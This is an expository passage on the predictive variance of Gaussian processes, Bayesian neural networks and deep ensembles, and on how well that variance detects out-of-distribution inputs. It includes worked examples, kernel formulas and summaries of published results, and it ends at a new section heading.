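# Predictive variance of Bayesian models where there are no data, and how well it detects unfamiliar inputs

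## Predictive variance, unfamiliar inputs and the argument that links them

A Bayesian model spreads probability over many possible explanations of its training data instead of using only the best one. These explanations can give different answers for a new input, so the model returns a spread along with each prediction, usually measured by the predictive variance. Researchers and engineers use this variance to choose which data to collect next and to decide when a person should check a prediction. They also take a high variance to mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data, and a low variance to mean that it is familiar.

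A small regression task, in which a model predicts a number rather than a category, shows why that reading seems natural. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) observed a sine wave with a little Gaussian noise only at two separated clusters of inputs. There are no training inputs in the gap between the clusters or in the region beyond them. The observations constrain the curve at both edges of the gap but not in the middle, so a curve that runs almost straight across fits the data as well as one that rises far and comes back. Foong and colleagues hold that a well-calibrated model, one whose uncertainty matches the size of its errors, should have low uncertainty near the clusters and high uncertainty both in the gap and far away. They add that the usual benchmark datasets cannot show whether a model behaves this way in the gap, because their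 test inputs are sampled uniformly from the full dataset and so fall among the training inputs.

### From prior to predictive variance

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to functions, or to the weights that determine a function, before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each candidate) and rescales the product to give new probabilities, the posterior. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) illustrate this in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by fitting a straight line, f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, to three training points, with a prior that centres both the intercept w₁ and the slope w₂ on zero. The three points determine the slope much better than the intercept, so the posterior leaves the slope close to the value that fits best and pulls the intercept towards zero.

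To predict at a new input x\*, the model does not pick one line. It averages over all of them, each with its posterior probability as its weight:

p(f\* | x\*, data) = ∫ p(f\* | x\*, w) p(w | data) dw

This is the predictive distribution of the function value f\*. A measurement at x\* would not return f\* itself, since the model treats every observation as a function value plus noise, y = f(x) + ε. The variance of the predicted measurement therefore has two parts:

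predictive variance = function variance + noise variance

Function variance comes from not knowing which function is right. Noise variance would remain even if we knew the right function. Much of the literature instead uses the terms epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which also apply to classification.

For a finite set of models, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, calculate the noise variance as the average of the variances the models predict, and the function variance as the variance of the models' means. Suppose two models both predict a noise variance of 0.25. At an input in the gap, their means are 1 and 3, so the function variance is 1 and the predictive variance is 1.25. At an input inside a cluster, their means are 1.9 and 2.1, so the function variance is 0.01 and the predictive variance is 0.26. Because the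 noise is the same everywhere in this example, all the change in predictive variance comes from the function variance. When the noise varies between inputs, a high predictive variance may reflect only a noisy measurement.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as noise in one model and as ignorance in another with more input features. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. They argue that function variance may persist, however large the dataset grows, in regions where the data source never produces inputs, and they doubt whether "epistemic" is still the right word for it.

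### The same split for class labels

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and entropy takes the place of variance. Entropy measures how open an outcome is. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one label is certain, to 1 bit at 50/50. The counterpart of the sum above is:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual models' predictions and corresponds to the noise. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the model's parameters. Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable models and the label is either A or B.

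| Probability of A under the two models | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so total entropy alone cannot distinguish the cases. Two models that both give 50/50, as they might for a blurred photograph, both represent the input as ambiguous, so learning which model is right would not make the label any more certain. If one model gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, learning which is right would remove almost all the uncertainty.

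In the 70/30 row, the two models favour opposite labels, yet mutual information stays low because each prediction is itself diffuse. Gillis and Trappenberg count this among the known weaknesses of the entropy split. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) goes further and argues that dividing total uncertainty into a sum may not be meaningful at all. Mutual information remains the standard choice, and Kirsch defends it, arguing that it has done well in practice and that it measures how far more data could reduce the uncertainty, which is what a data collector wants to know.

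### Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

A Gaussian process (GP) puts the prior directly on functions. Rasmussen and Williams define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution; here the variables are the function's values at different inputs. A kernel gives the prior covariance between the values at any two inputs. The most common one, the RBF kernel, is exp(−distance²/2l²), where the length scale l is roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. With l = 1, inputs one unit apart have a covariance of 0.61, and inputs three units apart have 0.01. One can picture inference as drawing functions from the prior and discarding those that miss the observations, but regression with Gaussian noise doesn't require sampling because the posterior has an exact formula. GPs are therefore useful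 for studying how Bayesian uncertainty behaves without approximation, though they scale badly to large datasets.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) puts a prior on the network's weights. The architecture and the weight prior together imply a prior over functions, though usually nobody chose that prior directly. The posterior is also a distribution over weights, and each prediction averages over it. No one can compute this average exactly for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate the posterior. The best-known method is the mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent of each other.

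Deep ensembles came into use as a simpler alternative to BNNs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble weights the networks equally, and the spread of their means serves as function variance. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the training set, which contains only about 63% of the distinct points, but this made performance worse. The networks in their final method therefore disagree only because of the randomness of training. The method has no explicit prior, but Kirsch and others treat the networks as samples from a distribution over possible trained models, so that their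 average approximates a Bayesian one. This is why ensembles and BNNs usually appear together in experiments.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input

Unfamiliar inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). D'Angelo and Henning use the term for inputs that are improbable under the distribution of the training inputs or lie outside its support, the region where that distribution has nonzero probability. They offer this only as a working definition and explain why a better one is hard to find.

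Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. If everything outside that part is OOD, then a familiar photograph with a trace of camera noise is probably OOD too. A cutoff on probability density has a different problem. In high dimensions, the densest region can hold so little total probability that samples almost never fall there, so an input at high density may still look like nothing in the dataset. The typical set, a concept from information theory, addresses this problem, but a test based on it has to examine groups of inputs, while a detector usually has to judge one input at a time.

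People also use the term "OOD" for different things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, which changes the look of an input but leaves its label valid (typed digits after training on handwritten ones), from semantic shift, which introduces classes the model has never seen (an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs). When a hospital buys a new scanner, its images undergo covariate shift, and its doctors may well prefer correct answers to frequent alarms. Semantic shift is further divided into near OOD, where the new class resembles the old ones in some way, and far OOD, where it does not. Li and colleagues also distinguish OOD inputs from rare inputs drawn from the training distribution, which may be anomalies but involve no shift. These rare inputs could count as OOD under D'Angelo and Henning's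 definition.

Experimenters mostly avoid the question by choosing two datasets. For example, they train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten object classes, then treat its test images as familiar and photographs of house numbers from SVHN as OOD. A detector gives each image a score, such as the mutual information, and flags the image as OOD when the score passes a threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged as unfamiliar against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution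 inputs. Lower is better.

A detector can have a good AUROC and a very poor FPR@95. If 90% of in-distribution inputs score below every OOD input, and the other 10% are so ambiguous that they score above every OOD input, the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs must fall among the scores of the ambiguous ones, above every OOD score, so FPR@95 is 100%. Neither metric depends on how often OOD inputs occur in practice.

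### The argument in four premises

The belief that model uncertainty detects OOD inputs is at least ten years old. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reasoned that a network should output high uncertainty on a completely different dataset because its inputs "would be far away from the training data". Gillis and Trappenberg still write in 2026 that OOD inputs are "precisely where epistemic uncertainty should be highest". Both statements compress several steps, and the full argument needs something like these four premises:

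1. The exact posterior has high function variance wherever training inputs are absent.
2. The approximation that people actually compute keeps that property.
3. Closeness to the training data, as the model measures it, is familiarity in the sense the user means.
4. Uncertainty about the answer can stand in for unfamiliarity of the input.

If all four hold, high variance marks unfamiliar inputs and low variance marks familiar ones.

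D'Angelo and Henning require that the functions the exact posterior retains agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. They find that a GP with an RBF kernel can meet this requirement on simple low-dimensional problems. The straight-line model does not meet it. With ten training points at x = −2 and ten at x = 2, a noise variance of 0.01, and independent standard normal priors on the intercept and slope, its function variance is about 0.0010 at either cluster and 0.0005 midway between them, so the model is most certain in the middle of the gap. At x = 10, the variance is about 0.013. Inference here is exact, and the variance is low in the gap because the prior excludes every function that bends. Once the data fix the line near both clusters, it can vary little between them. Whether variance is high where there are no data therefore depends on the prior, and a neural network's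 prior is much harder to inspect than a line's.

A suitable prior doesn't help if approximate inference loses the uncertainty it implies. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that exact Gaussian process inference gives extra uncertainty between two clusters of data, while two popular approximations for Bayesian neural networks lose it and are often more certain between the clusters than at the data.

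Whether the premise about closeness holds depends on how distance is measured. An RBF kernel on raw images measures distance pixel by pixel, and D'Angelo and Henning found, in experiments with images of handwritten digits, that some OOD images were closer to the training images than some in-distribution test images were. A neural network in effect measures distance between its internal representations, which training has shaped only to separate the known classes.

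Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which of the known classes is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. The two can differ in classification, but they seem to coincide in the sine-wave task, which makes the premise about the answer easy to overlook. A classifier of cats and dogs can only label an aeroplane as one or the other. If the aeroplane happens to share the features that distinguish cats from dogs, every plausible set of weights may give the same label with high probability, and mutual information will then be close to zero.

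That aeroplane is an example of one of the two errors a user can make by trusting the variance. The model gives a confident answer on an unfamiliar input, so the user has no reason to check it. The opposite error is to flag a familiar input as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, where some photographs show objects from several classes. These photographs come from the training distribution, but the uncertainty is high because more than one label is correct. Scoring by mutual information instead of total entropy should prevent some of these errors, since models that agree on an ambiguous image add nothing to the mutual information. It doesn't help with the aeroplane, because the model is already confident there.

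## Gaussian-process variance in the gap between two groups of data

The straight-line model was most certain in the middle of the gap, even though inference was exact. Its prior centred the slope and intercept on zero, but the model is also most certain there without such a prior, and the reason is easier to see in that case.

Take ten observations at x = −3 and ten at x = 3, each with a noise variance of 1, and a flat prior, which favours no intercept or slope over any other. The function variance is

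0.05 + x²/180

This gives 0.10 at either group and 0.05 midway between them. At x = 6, three units beyond the right-hand group, it gives 0.25.

The 0.10 is the variance of an average of ten observations. The line's height at any other x is a weighted sum of its heights at −3 and 3, with weights (3 − x)/6 and (3 + x)/6. The errors of the two group averages are independent, so the variance is 0.10 times the sum of the squared weights. Midway between the groups, both weights are 1/2, so the variance is 0.05. It is lower there because the model in effect uses all twenty observations to estimate the midpoint, but only ten to estimate the height at each group. At x = 6, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, so the variance rises to 0.25.

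A GP with an RBF kernel lets the function bend, which restores uncertainty in the gap. The amount restored depends on the gap's width relative to the kernel's length scale.

### The variance formula, worked for two observations

Suppose the prior mean is zero and someone wants to predict f\* = f(x\*) with a weighted sum of the n observed outputs, wᵀy. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k\* for the vector of kernel values between x\* and each training input, and σ² for the noise variance. Averaged over the prior and the noise, the squared error of this prediction is

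k(x\*, x\*) − 2wᵀk\* + wᵀ(K + σ²I)w

The first term is the prior variance at x\*, the second comes from the covariance between f\* and the outputs, and the third is the variance of the weighted sum itself. The error is smallest when w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*. Putting these weights back in gives

function variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

Because f\* and the outputs are jointly Gaussian, no predictor has a lower mean squared error than the weighted sum, and that error equals the posterior variance. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a reduction for the information the observations provide about f\*.

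For two noise-free observations at −a and +a, with a prior variance of 1, the calculation fits on a line. The covariance between the midpoint and each observation is r = exp(−a²/2l²). The observations are twice as far from each other as from the midpoint, so their own covariance is r⁴. The variance at the midpoint is therefore

1 − 2r²/(1 + r⁴)

The table compares the variance at the middle of the gap with the variance at x = 2a, which lies in the outer region at the same distance a from the nearest observation. The last column shows the variance if there were only one observation, at that distance.

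| Distance a | Midpoint of the gap | Outer region, at 2a | One observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5l | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| l | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2l | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At a = l, one observation removes 0.37 of the prior variance. The second removes another 0.28 at the midpoint, which is equally close to both observations, but less than 0.01 at 2a, which is three length scales away from it. A variance threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the outer input but not the midpoint, although both are equally far from the nearest observation. The gap has to be about four length scales wide before the variance at its midpoint is as high as it is far from all the data.

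### Length scales learned from smooth groups

People rarely know the length scale in advance, so they usually choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over functions in the prior. This calculation uses only the observed outputs, none of which are in the gap.

The length scale strongly affects the variance in the gap. If the edges of the two groups lie at −1 and 1, with one noise-free observation at each edge, the variance at the midpoint is 96% of the prior variance for a length scale of 0.5 and 3% for a length scale of 2. Long length scales fit well when each group covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of a curve, but the curve may still behave quite differently between the groups.

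Kemmler, Rodner and colleagues (2013), in *Nonparametric One-class Classification with Gaussian Processes*, show an extreme case in which every training output equals 1. A constant function, the smoothest possible, fits such data perfectly. In their example, with inputs roughly between 0 and 1, the negative log marginal likelihood (lower is better) falls from 8.38 at a length scale of 0.05 to 0.08 at 0.14 and −11.23 at 2.7. An optimiser would keep increasing the length scale until the variance was low everywhere or the matrix inversion failed.

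Favourable results for RBF variance tend to come from length scales set by hand. D'Angelo and Henning trained GPs and neural networks on fifty points from two concentric rings, with radii of 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty both between the rings and in the hole at the centre, while a ReLU network did not. But they had set the length scale to 1, so the gap between the rings was four length scales wide and the hole was six across. With a length scale of 4, the same gap would have been one length scale wide.

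Accuracy on ordinary test data is little help in choosing a length scale. D'Angelo and Henning also ran exact GP regression on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 against 1, with 1,000 training images per pair. Length scales of 1, 5 and 10 all gave a test accuracy of about 99.4%. With images of clothing as the OOD inputs, the function variance had AUROCs of 0.893, 0.979 and 0.990 respectively. With the remaining digits as OOD inputs, the AUROCs were 0.849, 0.892 and 0.884, differences smaller than the variation between pairs of digits.

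### Smooth kernels and the no-empty-ball property

So far each side of the gap has held a single observation, at −l or l. Adding two more, at −2l and 2l, lowers the variance at the midpoint from 0.35 to 0.24, even though they are farther from the midpoint than the first two. The extra observations give information about the function's slope at each edge of the gap, and a function from an RBF prior is so smooth that its slope at the edge helps to predict its values well into the gap.

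Functions drawn from an RBF prior are analytic, so their values on any open region, however small, determine them everywhere. In the limit, data in one region could therefore remove the variance in another region that has no data.

Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, prove that a GP's variance can shrink to zero in a gap that contains no data. The result depends on whether the kernel has the no-empty-ball property, which they introduced in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007). A kernel has this property if the variance at a point can shrink to zero only when training inputs come arbitrarily close to that point, so that no ball around it stays empty. The RBF kernel lacks the property, and its noise-free variance tends to zero at every point of the input space once the training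 inputs become dense in any open region.

The proof compares the functions that different kernels allow inside a ball containing no data. The function space of a less smooth kernel always contains a bump that is positive at the point in question and zero outside the ball, including at every training input. No amount of data outside the ball rules out this bump, so some variance remains. The function space of the RBF kernel contains no such bump, because its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero throughout one region is zero everywhere.

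Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, where "Gaussian kernel" is another name for the RBF kernel, work out how fast the variance disappears. For n noise-free observations anywhere in an interval of length L, with a prior variance of 1, the variance throughout the interval is at most

2(√2·L/l)²ⁿ / n!

Ten observations on an interval one length scale long lower this bound to 0.0006, even if all ten lie in the leftmost tenth of the interval. In a two-dimensional example, a grid of inputs covered one-sixteenth of a square, in one corner, and the length scale was half the square's side. With the RBF kernel, the variance was close to zero well outside that corner and low over the rest of the square. With two Matérn kernels, it rose quickly from the edge of the data outward.

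Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that controls how smooth the functions are. Karvonen and Oates show that, at points within one unit of the nearest training input, the variance under a Matérn kernel is at least C·δ²ᵛ, where δ is the distance to that input. The constant C does not depend on the number or location of the training inputs, so data elsewhere cannot reduce the variance below this bound.

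The roughest common member of the family, ν = 1/2, has the kernel exp(−distance/l). In the two-observation example with a = 0.5l, it leaves a variance of 0.46 at the midpoint, compared with 0.03 for the RBF kernel. At the same distance outside the pair, the variance is higher, at 0.63. Data on both sides therefore lower the variance in a gap under rough kernels too. However, in one dimension without noise, further observations beyond the two edges have no effect inside the gap under this kernel. Distant data have a strong effect there only under very smooth kernels.

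According to Karvonen and Oates, re-estimating the length scale does not fix the problem with the RBF kernel. A shorter length scale slows the loss of variance, but it does so both at the data and in the gap. They advise against using the RBF kernel by default and suggest a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 instead.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary datasets. The fast rates require noise-free observations. With noise, Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance goes to zero but give no rate, so their theorem can't be used to work out how many observations are enough. Numerical precision is another limitation. With a length scale of twice the interval, eight evenly spaced inputs already bring the matrix K to the limit of standard precision, and software commonly adds a little artificial noise to keep the inversion stable. In two or more dimensions, there are also exceptions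 where the variance does not go to zero, for example away from a line or the surface of a sphere that contains all the training inputs.

Low variance in a gap can be justified. Someone who knows that a function is analytic can learn all of it from one region. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a sine wave modelled with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. Under the periodic kernel, an observation one full period away is as informative as an observation at the input itself, so the variance stays low far from the data. The periodic kernel also predicted better, with a mean squared test error of 0.014 against 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the error varied a good deal between runs. They conclude that prior knowledge that improves generalisation can make the variance worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

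### A variance that ignores the observed outputs

The variance formula contains the training inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not the observed values y. As long as the kernel and its parameters are fixed, changing y does not change the variance.

Suppose an engineer takes one measurement in the middle of a gap, and it comes out ten standard deviations from the prediction. This is strong evidence that the kernel is wrong for the gap. The predicted mean moves toward the new value, but the variance around it drops by exactly as much as if the measurement had matched the prediction.

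Geostatisticians estimate quantities such as ore grades between drill holes with kriging, which is GP regression under an older name. Each estimate comes with a kriging variance, and geostatisticians have complained for decades about its use as a measure of reliability. Goovaerts (1998), in *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, a message to a mailing list, writes that people often misuse the variance this way. He argues that they are assuming the size of the errors depends only on the layout of the data and not on their values. This rarely holds, because the local variability of the ground usually changes across a study area. Two gaps of equal width get the same kriging variance even if the ore grades around one are nearly constant and those around the other vary widely from hole to hole. In a mailing-list exchange with the mining engineer Pilger, another correspondent quotes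 the geostatisticians Journel and Rossi, who call the kriging variance a model-dependent "ranking of data configurations" and generally no measure of local accuracy.

One reply is to stop treating the kernel's parameters as known. *A comparison between Bayesian and ordinary kriging based on validation criteria* (2023) points out that the usual equations take the estimated parameters as exact and so leave out their estimation error. A full Bayesian treatment puts a prior on the parameters θ and averages over them:

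p(f\* | data) = ∫ p(f\* | data, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

*From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026), a review of fifty years of spatial statistics, gives the same formula and warns that a single fitted covariance can understate uncertainty, particularly when the data only weakly constrain its range or smoothness. This is often the case when the data form two groups with a gap between them.

The outputs now affect the variance by determining how probable each θ is and by changing the predicted means, which can differ between values of θ and so add to the variance. In the earlier example with observations at −1 and 1, suppose both outputs equal 1 and the data leave length scales of 0.5 and 2 equally probable. At the midpoint, the variances are 0.96 and 0.03, which average 0.50. The predicted means are 0.27 and 1.10, and the variance between them adds 0.17. The total is 0.67, compared with 0.03 for the longer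 length scale alone.

Averaging over the parameters helps only to the extent that the data leave them uncertain. If the groups are large and smooth, nearly all the probability may fall on long length scales, and the variance in the gap is low again. With averaging, a surprising measurement does raise the variance, because it makes short length scales more probable. But if the kernel has one length scale for the whole input space, this change is not confined to the gap where the measurement was made.

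Another reply is to replace the GP with a Student-t process, which gives extreme functions more probability. It arises when the overall scale of the kernel is unknown and has a suitable prior. For a fixed length scale and noise-free data, the variance is the GP variance multiplied by

(ν − 2 + yᵀK⁻¹y) / (ν − 2 + n)

Here ν, unrelated to the Matérn parameter, sets how heavy the tails are. The term yᵀK⁻¹y grows when the outputs are implausible under the kernel. With ν = 5 and observations half a length scale on either side of the midpoint, outputs of 1 and 1 are plausible and give a midpoint variance of 0.03, much as before. Outputs of 3 and −3, a large jump over one length scale, raise it to 0.30.

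This makes the stated uncertainty more accurate when the kernel's scale is wrong. It does not affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because the factor is the same at every x\*. The ranking of inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Coker and Doshi-Velez's workshop paper *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data* (2023) studies what happens when the kernel does not suit the function. They report that learning the kernel's parameters from the training data typically gives the best generalisation on in-distribution test data but can still give poor results on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Of the three remedies they tried, they found some evidence for Student-t processes and for a method that learns the function's smoothness along with the other parameters, but not for deep kernel learning, which passes the inputs through a neural network before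 applying the kernel. The remedies were meant to improve generalisation on OOD inputs, which does not necessarily make a model better at recognising them.

### Variance as a density estimate

A variance that does not depend on the outputs has an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It depends only on where the training inputs lie, which is the information a detector needs.

D'Angelo and Henning make this case by rewriting the variance as

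k(x\*, x\*) − Σᵢ βᵢ k(x\*, xᵢ)

where each βᵢ depends on x\* and all the training inputs. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training input and adds the bumps up to estimate how densely the data lie at x\*. An RBF kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, so they describe its function variance loosely as a constant minus p(x), the density of the inputs. On this reading uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data. They expect the analogy to weaken on high-dimensional inputs, and it does not carry over to many of the kernels that neural networks induce.

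Kemmler and colleagues used GP variance to detect unfamiliar inputs in one-class classification, where the training set contains only familiar examples. They labelled every training example 1, fitted a GP and scored new inputs by their predictive variance. Their main comparison used 101 categories of photographs. For each category, they trained on 15 images and tested on the rest, mixed with unrelated background images. With colour features, the variance reached an average AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.746 at best for support vector data description, an established method that fits the smallest possible sphere around the training data. With grey-scale features, the two methods scored 0.692 and 0.690 respectively.

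The same method found defects in wire ropes after training on ten metres of intact rope. Its AUROC was 0.932 on a rope with obvious defects and 0.768 on one whose defects even an expert found hard to see. These scores were slightly higher than those of support vector data description and much higher than those of a mixture of Gaussians. *Automatic Identification of Novel Bacteria* reports that GP novelty scores also beat both of these methods at identifying unknown bacterial strains. On a thousand categories from ImageNet, however, Kemmler and colleagues found no significant difference between the variance and the competing methods. The results show that GP variance can be a reasonably good novelty score, at least with a kernel that suits the inputs and a length scale that does not come from the marginal likelihood.

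They don't show that the variance is a density estimate. One difficulty is that D'Angelo and Henning assume the weights βᵢ are non-negative, as they must be in a density estimate, but they can be negative. With training inputs at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1 and no noise, the weights at x\* = 2 are −0.37 for the observation at 0 and 0.83 for the one at 1. The negative weight is a mild form of the effect seen with the straight line, where extending the trend beyond the data meant subtracting the farther group from the nearer one.

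A more serious difficulty appears when many observations share a location. Suppose n observations lie at one input, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. One length scale away, the function variance is

1 − 0.37·n/(n + 0.01)

With one observation at that input, the variance is 0.636, and with a hundred it is 0.632. When there is little noise, the first observation gives almost all the information that observations there can give, so the variance depends far more on whether the data cover a region than on how densely they fill it.

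The density reading becomes accurate when the noise is very large. If σ² is much greater than n, the matrix K + σ²I is almost a multiple of the identity, and the variance is approximately

k(x\*, x\*) − (1/σ²) Σᵢ k(x\*, xᵢ)²

When the noise is large, the predictive variance is approximately a constant minus a density estimate, because the square of an RBF kernel is another RBF kernel with a shorter length scale. But the reduction is then tiny everywhere, and the model has learned very little about the function. Something similar happens without noise if the length scale is so short that the training inputs are almost uncorrelated. Even a familiar test input then tends to be many length scales from every training input, so its variance is nearly as high as that of an unfamiliar one.

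The difference between coverage and density matters when a dataset contains stray points. Suppose a single misfiled example lands in the middle of a gap four length scales wide. With a noise variance of 0.01, it cuts the predictive variance there from 0.96 to about 0.01. In a dataset of two hundred observations, it would barely change a density estimate, which would still show the region as nearly empty. The low variance is reasonable for predicting the function near the stray point, provided that the measurement was accurate and the length scale is right. However, it does not indicate that inputs in that region are rare.

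## How the prior of a neural network shapes its uncertainty where there are no data

A BNN's prior on weights has no parameter like the length scale of an RBF kernel, which indicates when to expect low variance in a gap in the data. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless presents Bayesian inference as a principled way to get higher uncertainty where training data are few. One can check whether exact inference does this in the infinite-width limit, where the network becomes a GP with a known kernel.

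### From activation function to kernel

A network with one hidden layer of H units computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(wⱼ·x + cⱼ)

where h is the activation function, for example the ReLU, h(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the prior makes all weights and biases independent Gaussians with mean zero, and gives each output weight vⱼ a variance of σ_w²/H. At a fixed input, the output is then a sum of many independent random terms plus a Gaussian bias. By the central limit theorem, as *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the sum becomes Gaussian as H grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the network becomes a GP. Dividing by H keeps the variance from growing with the number of units.

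The kernel of this GP is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(z) h(z′)]

where σ_b² is the prior variance of the biases, and z and z′ are the values that one hidden unit receives at x and x′. These values are jointly Gaussian with covariance k⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d, for inputs with d coordinates. Once someone has set the two prior variances, only the activation function is left to determine the kernel. For the ReLU, the expectation has an exact form:

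k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k⁰(x, x) k⁰(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

cos θ = k⁰(x, x′) / √(k⁰(x, x) k⁰(x′, x′))

The square root grows with the magnitudes of the two inputs. The last bracket depends only on the angle θ between them, measured after adding a constant coordinate for the bias. It falls from π when they point in the same direction to 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give two reasons why the interpretation of an RBF kernel's predictive variance in terms of data density does not carry over to this kernel. The kernel's prior variance changes with the input, and they found no relation between its covariance and the distance between inputs.

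With a single input coordinate x and σ_w = σ_b = 1, the prior variance is 1.5 + x²/2, which grows from 1.5 at the origin to 6 at x = 3 and 51.5 at x = 10. The network's outputs at −1 and 1 have a prior correlation of 0.66, while its outputs at 4 and 6, which are just as far apart, have a correlation of 0.99.

The variance in a gap therefore depends on where the gap is. With the ReLU kernel and noise-free observations at −1 and 1, the variance at the midpoint is 0.081. With observations at 4 and 6, it is 0.00016, about 500 times smaller. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 gives 0.35 in both cases.

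Each ReLU unit bends the function at one point, where the unit's input crosses zero. Under this prior, half of these points lie between −1 and 1, but only 2.5% lie between 4 and 6, and the units that bend the function there tend to bend it less, so functions from the prior are nearly straight between 4 and 6. With a noise variance of 0.01, the function variance is 0.005 at the midpoint and just over 0.009 at either observation, so the network is most certain in the middle of the gap, as a straight-line model is. Most practitioners standardise their inputs, which moves the data to the region where the functions bend most, but a gap can still lie to one side of that region.

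### Three networks that fit the same two clusters

D'Angelo and Henning compared activation functions using 20 training points drawn from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression so that inference in infinitely wide networks was exact. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network solved the task, but its uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. Networks with other common activation functions also fitted the points well but had very different uncertainty away from them.

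A network with a cosine activation did much better, and its kernel explains why. For one hidden layer it is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) [exp(−σ_w²‖x − x′‖²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²‖x + x′‖²/2d − 2σ_b²)]

The first exponential is an RBF kernel with length scale √d/σ_w. The second soon vanishes as the inputs move away from the origin, and a large bias variance also suppresses it. The resulting uncertainty map looked the same as the RBF kernel's, with low uncertainty only around the clusters.

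They also tried an RBF network, in which each hidden unit responds to inputs near its own centre. Its uncertainty was high around the clusters and in the gap, but faded towards the edges of the plot. The prior draws the centres from a Gaussian around the origin, so few units respond to distant inputs and the functions hardly vary there. If the centres are spread more widely, the uncertainty fades farther from the origin.

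For finite networks, D'Angelo and Henning used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle. With a long enough run, it approaches the exact posterior. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks. When they turned the task into classification, the ReLU network's samples again agreed in regions without data. Approximation alone is therefore unlikely to cause the ReLU result, though the comparison was made by eye, from plots of two-dimensional problems.

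The weight prior, like the activation, affects the uncertainty away from the data. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on the same network with two priors, one that divides the weight variance by the layer width and one that does not. Both fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly. We would expect a difference, because with 100 hidden units the second prior makes the variance that comes through those units 100 times larger.

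There is no standard prior for the weights of a Bayesian neural network (BNN). The benchmark *probly* (2026) uses a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it centres the prior on pretrained weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that the ratio of function variance to noise variance in BNNs is highly sensitive to the prior. It also cites work suggesting that some approximations give better estimates than exact inference, because common priors such as independent Gaussians can be poor.

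### From two clusters to images of digits

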